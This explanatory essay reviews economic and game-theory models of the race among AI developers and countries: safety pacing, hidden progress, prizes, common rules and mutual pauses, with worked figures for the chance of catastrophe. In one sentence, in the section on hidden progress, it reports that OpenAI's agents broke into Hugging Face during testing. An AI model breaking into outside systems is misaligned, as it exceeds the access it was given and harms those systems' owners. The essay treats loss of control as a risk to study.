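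The heads of two leading developers have described their own position similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying in January that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

### A race decided by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that later ones build on. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where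 e is enmity, meaning how much the team minds losing.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Giving up a little safety raises a team's chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a greater risk. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so:

chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is larger than en

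If capability and skimping on safety count equally in deciding who wins the race (μ = 1), and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. With two teams that mind losing half as much (e = 0.5), it falls to zero.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. But each team in this model chooses its safety level only once, whereas real companies can speed up or slow down when a rival does.

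### Two companies that can react to each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research and institutions meanwhile improve at a steady speed, g, which is slower than racing. They determine a safety threshold, the most capable AI that people can handle without danger. When the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both companies' profits for good. The rate at which disasters strike is called the hazard, λ. Each company's profit at any moment is:

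profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A company's progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate, β. Companies discount future profits at rate r. In this model, a company paces when it advances exactly as fast as the safety threshold.

A stream of profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate k is worth 1/(r + λ − k) today, because the chance of disaster reduces its value just as discounting does. If both companies pace, profits grow at g(α − β) without danger. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but both companies face the hazard. With a constant hazard above the threshold, the values are:

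- both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- both race: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing together is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the companies get when both race. They prefer to pace together if the hazard is at least that high. Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5 in one example, which puts the cutoff at 0.5. The unit of time is arbitrary, and the numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

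Even when both companies prefer joint pacing, they may not pace. Suppose each had to choose one speed for good, without being able to respond to the other. Starting level at the safety threshold, one company's payoffs would be:

| | Hazard 0.3 | Hazard 0.9 | Hazard 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| It races, its rival paces | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Both race | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
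| It paces, its rival races | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

At a hazard of 0.9, both companies prefer pacing together (0.40) to racing together (0.34). Yet each does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 0.42 instead of 0.40 if the other paces and 0.34 instead of 0.26 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so companies that couldn't react to each other would both race.

Being able to react changes the outcome. If a company knows that its rival will race as soon as it breaks away, it can expect 0.34 from breaking away instead of 0.42, so it keeps pacing. Joint pacing is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its plan alone. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

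- **Low risk** (below (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 here): the companies race, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing.
- **Middle risk** (from 0.5 to (1 − g)α, or 1 here): pacing and racing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.
- **High risk** (above 1): pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not.

Companies can keep racing at middle levels of risk because the danger depends on how far the leading company has advanced. A company that slows alone loses ground, and its rival soon brings the danger back. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.340 if it slows until its rival catches up and 0.345 if it races from the start.

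At high risk, the leader has reason to slow down even if its rival never will. If it paces instead of racing, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but avoids a hazard that would cost it more. If two companies are tied in the race and one pauses, the other takes the lead and soon wants to stop too.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because companies gain less by outrunning it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. But if the companies are already far above the threshold, they may race even where pacing would otherwise be an equilibrium, because they would have to wait too long for safety research to catch up.

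"Low risk" here means low for the companies, which lose only their future profits in a disaster. A risk they find worth taking could be intolerable to everyone else. In this model, governments therefore have a reason to act even when the companies can coordinate.

In some models, even growing danger does not restrain competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which competitors rush to deploy a technology although its expected value is negative. If a catastrophe would hit everyone no matter who caused it, the danger does not affect each competitor's choice, which depends only on the advantage of going first. Greater risk then widens the gap between what competitors do and what would be best for society. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is about whether slowing down makes a company safer, which it does if its rival slows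 in response.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

A company can't respond to a breakaway that it can't see. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider a version in which a company's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, after a lag of L. A company that breaks away then races for that long while its rival is still pacing. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.9, its payoff is:

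payoff from breaking away = 0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L)

A company that secretly races gets a payoff of 0.34 if its rival reacts at once, and the payoff approaches 0.42 as the rival's lag in reacting, L, grows. It passes 0.40, the value of pacing, when L reaches about 0.61. Pacing can hold only if the lag is shorter than that, because with a longer lag each company gains by secretly racing. By the time the rival notices, the company has a lead that the rival can't close, since both now move at full speed.

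The lag matters only when the hazard is moderate. If the hazard is low, the companies race even with prompt deployment, and if it is high enough, they can sustain pacing however long the lag is.

Developers keep finished models to themselves, sometimes for months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators placed inside companies could shorten the lag by reporting progress before release. These reports would let each company check that the others are keeping pace, which is another reason for the first step of Amodei's plan, besides catching unsafe practices.

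But the reports would have to reach competitors, and Anthropic had METR leave out evidence that might have helped competitors go faster. Evaluators would need to reveal how capable an AI is without revealing how the company built it. The racing model also assumes that only deployed AI is dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a company may be endangered by a rival's AI that it doesn't know exists.

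More transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company's decision to stop is permanent, and its rival hears of it after a delay. Each company is also unsure whether its rival is willing to stop at all, and in one example puts the chance at 8 percent. If news of a stop takes an average of three time units to arrive, the two can coordinate on stopping together. If it takes one unit, they race until disaster, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes half a unit, a willing company can safely stop first, since a willing rival will soon follow.

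This is consistent with what Armstrong and his co-authors found about information. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but can use that knowledge only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In the later models, a company learns whether its rival has slowed and can match that choice. Information about a competitor's progress is most useful for restraint when it comes quickly enough to act on.

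### How slowly developers would go under a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much difference a common rule would make. In Gan's model, three developers pass through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. Going slowly gives safety research more time, but it also means living with dangerous models for longer.

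| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for racing are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the model until racing developers chose to spend 50 percent. Gan then used the model to calculate how much more slowly the same developers would go if they chose one pace together to maximize their combined payoff.

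The developers would go very slowly because they lose little by waiting. The model discounts the future by 3 percent a year and doesn't count income from customers along the way, so an extra 51 months reduces their eventual payoff by about 12 percent, while their chance of surviving to collect it rises from 25 to 94 percent. They can finish with only 0.06 percent of their compute because the total supply doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold over the 69 months. If companies that slowed their research also bought fewer chips, the takeoff period would last much longer.

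The model also omits foreign competitors. By the Institute for Progress's figures, even the 12-month delay would erase nearly all of the American lead, and a 51-month delay would put China far ahead unless the rule also bound Chinese developers.

### The prize and the unshared danger

Gan then asks what makes the developers race. At the end, each developer keeps a stake if there is no catastrophe, and there is a prize for commercial leadership, which an earlier finisher is more likely to win. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

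The developers' willingness to wait depends on how much danger each extra month removes. Under a common rule, a month's delay costs them only 0.25 percent in discounting, so they accept it if it lowers the total hazard by at least that much. For a racing developer, the calculation has three steps:

1. A month's delay costs it the same 0.25 percent in discounting.
2. The delay also lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. Because the prize makes up half of its expected payoff, this costs another 2.5 percent.
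3. It counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds, so the delay must remove three times as much danger to be worth the combined 2.75 percent.

A racing developer will therefore wait a month only if doing so lowers the hazard by at least about 8.3 percent, 33 times the reduction developers would require under a common rule.

Developers race both because they compete for the prize and because they don't count all the danger they add, but Gan can't assign each cause a fixed share of the risk, because the shares depend on which is removed first. If the prize stops depending on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, and making each developer count all the danger it adds then lowers it to 6 percent. In that order, the contest for the prize accounts for 91 percent of the total drop. If developers first count all the danger they add, the chance falls from 75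 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, so the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the drop. The order matters because a developer that counts a third of the danger gives every reason for speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger as one that counts all of it.

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed:

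| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share, removing it first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removing it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

So the contest is the larger cause on average if AI is very dangerous, and the unshared danger is the larger cause if AI is only fairly dangerous. Both figures for the danger are judgments. The 25 percent is the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

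The calibration fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Impatience and the unshared danger would then push developers past the 50 percent research share without any contest, leaving nothing to attribute to the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, though the model's figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff.

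It also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, which is quite possible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months. A takeoff that short wouldn't end the race. If the value of a head start stays the same in Gan's model, developers facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows.

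### When one developer slows alone

One developer's restraint does much less than a common rule in Gan's model. Suppose one of the three cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would require. The other two slow down only a little:

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
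| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, adopting the limit alone achieves less than a third of what it would achieve if it applied to everyone. These are also much greater sacrifices than any company has made, including Anthropic's six-week delay.

When one developer slows slightly, its rivals' chances of winning improve, and they may either slow down or speed up in response. Gan finds that, with three nearly level developers, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each developer's stake and speed up if it is worth less. The main calibration sets the prize at exactly three times the stake, so a small act of restraint does not change the rivals' speed.

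Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful that competitors will follow one company's example. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. This can leave every company better off.

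In both models, rivals may slow down when one company does, but Gan finds the effect small compared with that of a common rule. The company's commitment to slow down also has to be credible. Its competitors have little reason to follow if it can quietly resume racing, and Anthropic alone decides when its delay ends.

### More competitors

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that splitting the same resources among more companies makes the race to AGI more dangerous, because each company spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a certain number, the companies keep racing even though AGI has become a bad bet for all of them. Dziuda explains that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

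The same tipping point determines whether limits on compute help. With many competitors, giving each company more resources raises the chance of catastrophe. With only a few, it can lower that chance, since each company can do more safety work as well as move faster. A cap on compute could therefore raise the chance of catastrophe in an industry with few companies. A publicly funded developer that put safety first could also help if it led private companies to be more cautious.

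Gan also finds that extra competitors add risk. Two racing developers put 11 percent of their compute into capability research, three put in 50 percent, and four put in 95 percent. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. Gan assumes here that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises.

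These results conflict with a common aim of competition policy, helping newcomers challenge the leaders. They also complicate the charge that developers who ask for regulation want a cartel. Bueno de Mesquita notes that companies may want common rules to relieve the pressure to skimp on safety. Rules sought for this self-interested reason can still benefit the public.

Companies may also delay deploying AI without any rule requiring it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that first-mover advantage can lead companies to deploy too early, but that they may also wait to learn about the dangers from a rival's experiments.

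### Open research and the White House Accord

In Gan's model, developers would slow to the pace of a common rule if each immediately published every discovery about capabilities. None could get ahead, so the contest would end. Each discovery would also advance all the developers, so each developer would bear the full danger of the research it added. For the same three developers, ending the contest without sharing discoveries leaves twice as much risk as sharing them would.

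Gan presents this as an ideal case and lists three ways real openness falls short of it. Developers can publish late and keep a head start in the meantime, they can hold back their most valuable research, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish. A developer that secretly stopped publishing would gain an advantage over all the others, so openness would have to be enforced. Releasing a finished model for download, as many Chinese developers do, shares much less than publishing the research behind it.

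Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race. Its signatories promise audits and safety teams but can still choose their speed, so each gains as much as before by going faster.

The audits might still reduce the danger by leading companies to do more safety work. If every developer in the model had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if the developers didn't respond by raising the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent. The model doesn't include the auditing process, so it can't show whether the Accord will make companies do more safety work.

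### When countries would choose a pause

Governments can impose limits on their own companies, but they face a similar choice among themselves. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute the common claim that a country always gains by racing towards superintelligence. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a country whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a racing country wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which would do harm C to each country.

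If one country would pause as long as the other did, a mutual pause can hold, though each must trust the other. If C is large enough, a country pauses even while its rival races. Their formulas give these results when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a faster pace strongly improves a country's chances:

| Outcome | Two equal countries | One country would win 80% of the time at equal effort |
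|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 2.9 |
| The leader pauses and the follower races | Never | C from 2.9 to 3.1 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.1 |

So if losing control would be twice as bad as winning is good, two equal countries could agree to pause, but mistrust could also lead them to race. If losing control would be ten times as bad, each would pause whatever the other did.

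Anthropic expects a large American lead to make China more willing to discuss safety. In this model, a large lead gives the follower more to gain by cutting corners, so it joins a pause only if C is above 3.1, compared with 1.6 when the countries are level. But once C is that high, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the countries no longer return to racing out of mistrust.

The model probably makes pausing look too attractive, because in it a country that pauses keeps developing AI slowly and with perfect safety. That country still wins 18 percent of the time against an equal rival that races. A country that actually stopped its work would give up that chance.

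Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious danger, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly open letters, Western opinion polls and government measures from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025. They give no evidence of how China's leaders weigh the danger. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad agreement that developers can build it safely.

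### How much depends on what winning is worth

In all these models, competitors race less when they gain less from being ahead. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when the prize makes up half of the industry's final value. When it makes up a quarter, racing developers put only 8 percent of their compute into capability research, and the chance falls to 49 percent. When it makes up three quarters, they put in 95 percent, and the chance rises to 81 percent. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if the winning country's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal countries can agree to pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6.

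Whether companies race depends on how much each takes from its rival, as well as on how fast the whole industry grows. If α falls from 2 to 1.5 and β from 1 to 0.5 in Fudenberg and Koh's example, the profits of companies that advance together grow as quickly as before, so the companies prefer joint pacing at the same hazard of 0.5. But unrestrained racing stops being an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.75 instead of 1, because a leader gives up less by slowing down.

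The lead among AI companies changes often, which suggests that finishing a few months early is worth fairly little in ordinary business. If so, developers have less reason to race than in Gan's main calibration. But companies and governments act on what they believe winning is worth. Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" describes a winner-take-all contest, and governments that see AI that way will find restraint harder to accept.

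Nobody has measured the quantities that these models rely on most. Economists might eventually estimate from sales data how much a company's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rivals'. Measuring how quickly safety research makes more capable AI safe to build is much harder, because researchers don't agree on what would count as safe. There is also no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the hazard. So for now, the models can show which way a change in the hazard would push competitors, but not which of Fudenberg and Koh's three regions the industry is in.
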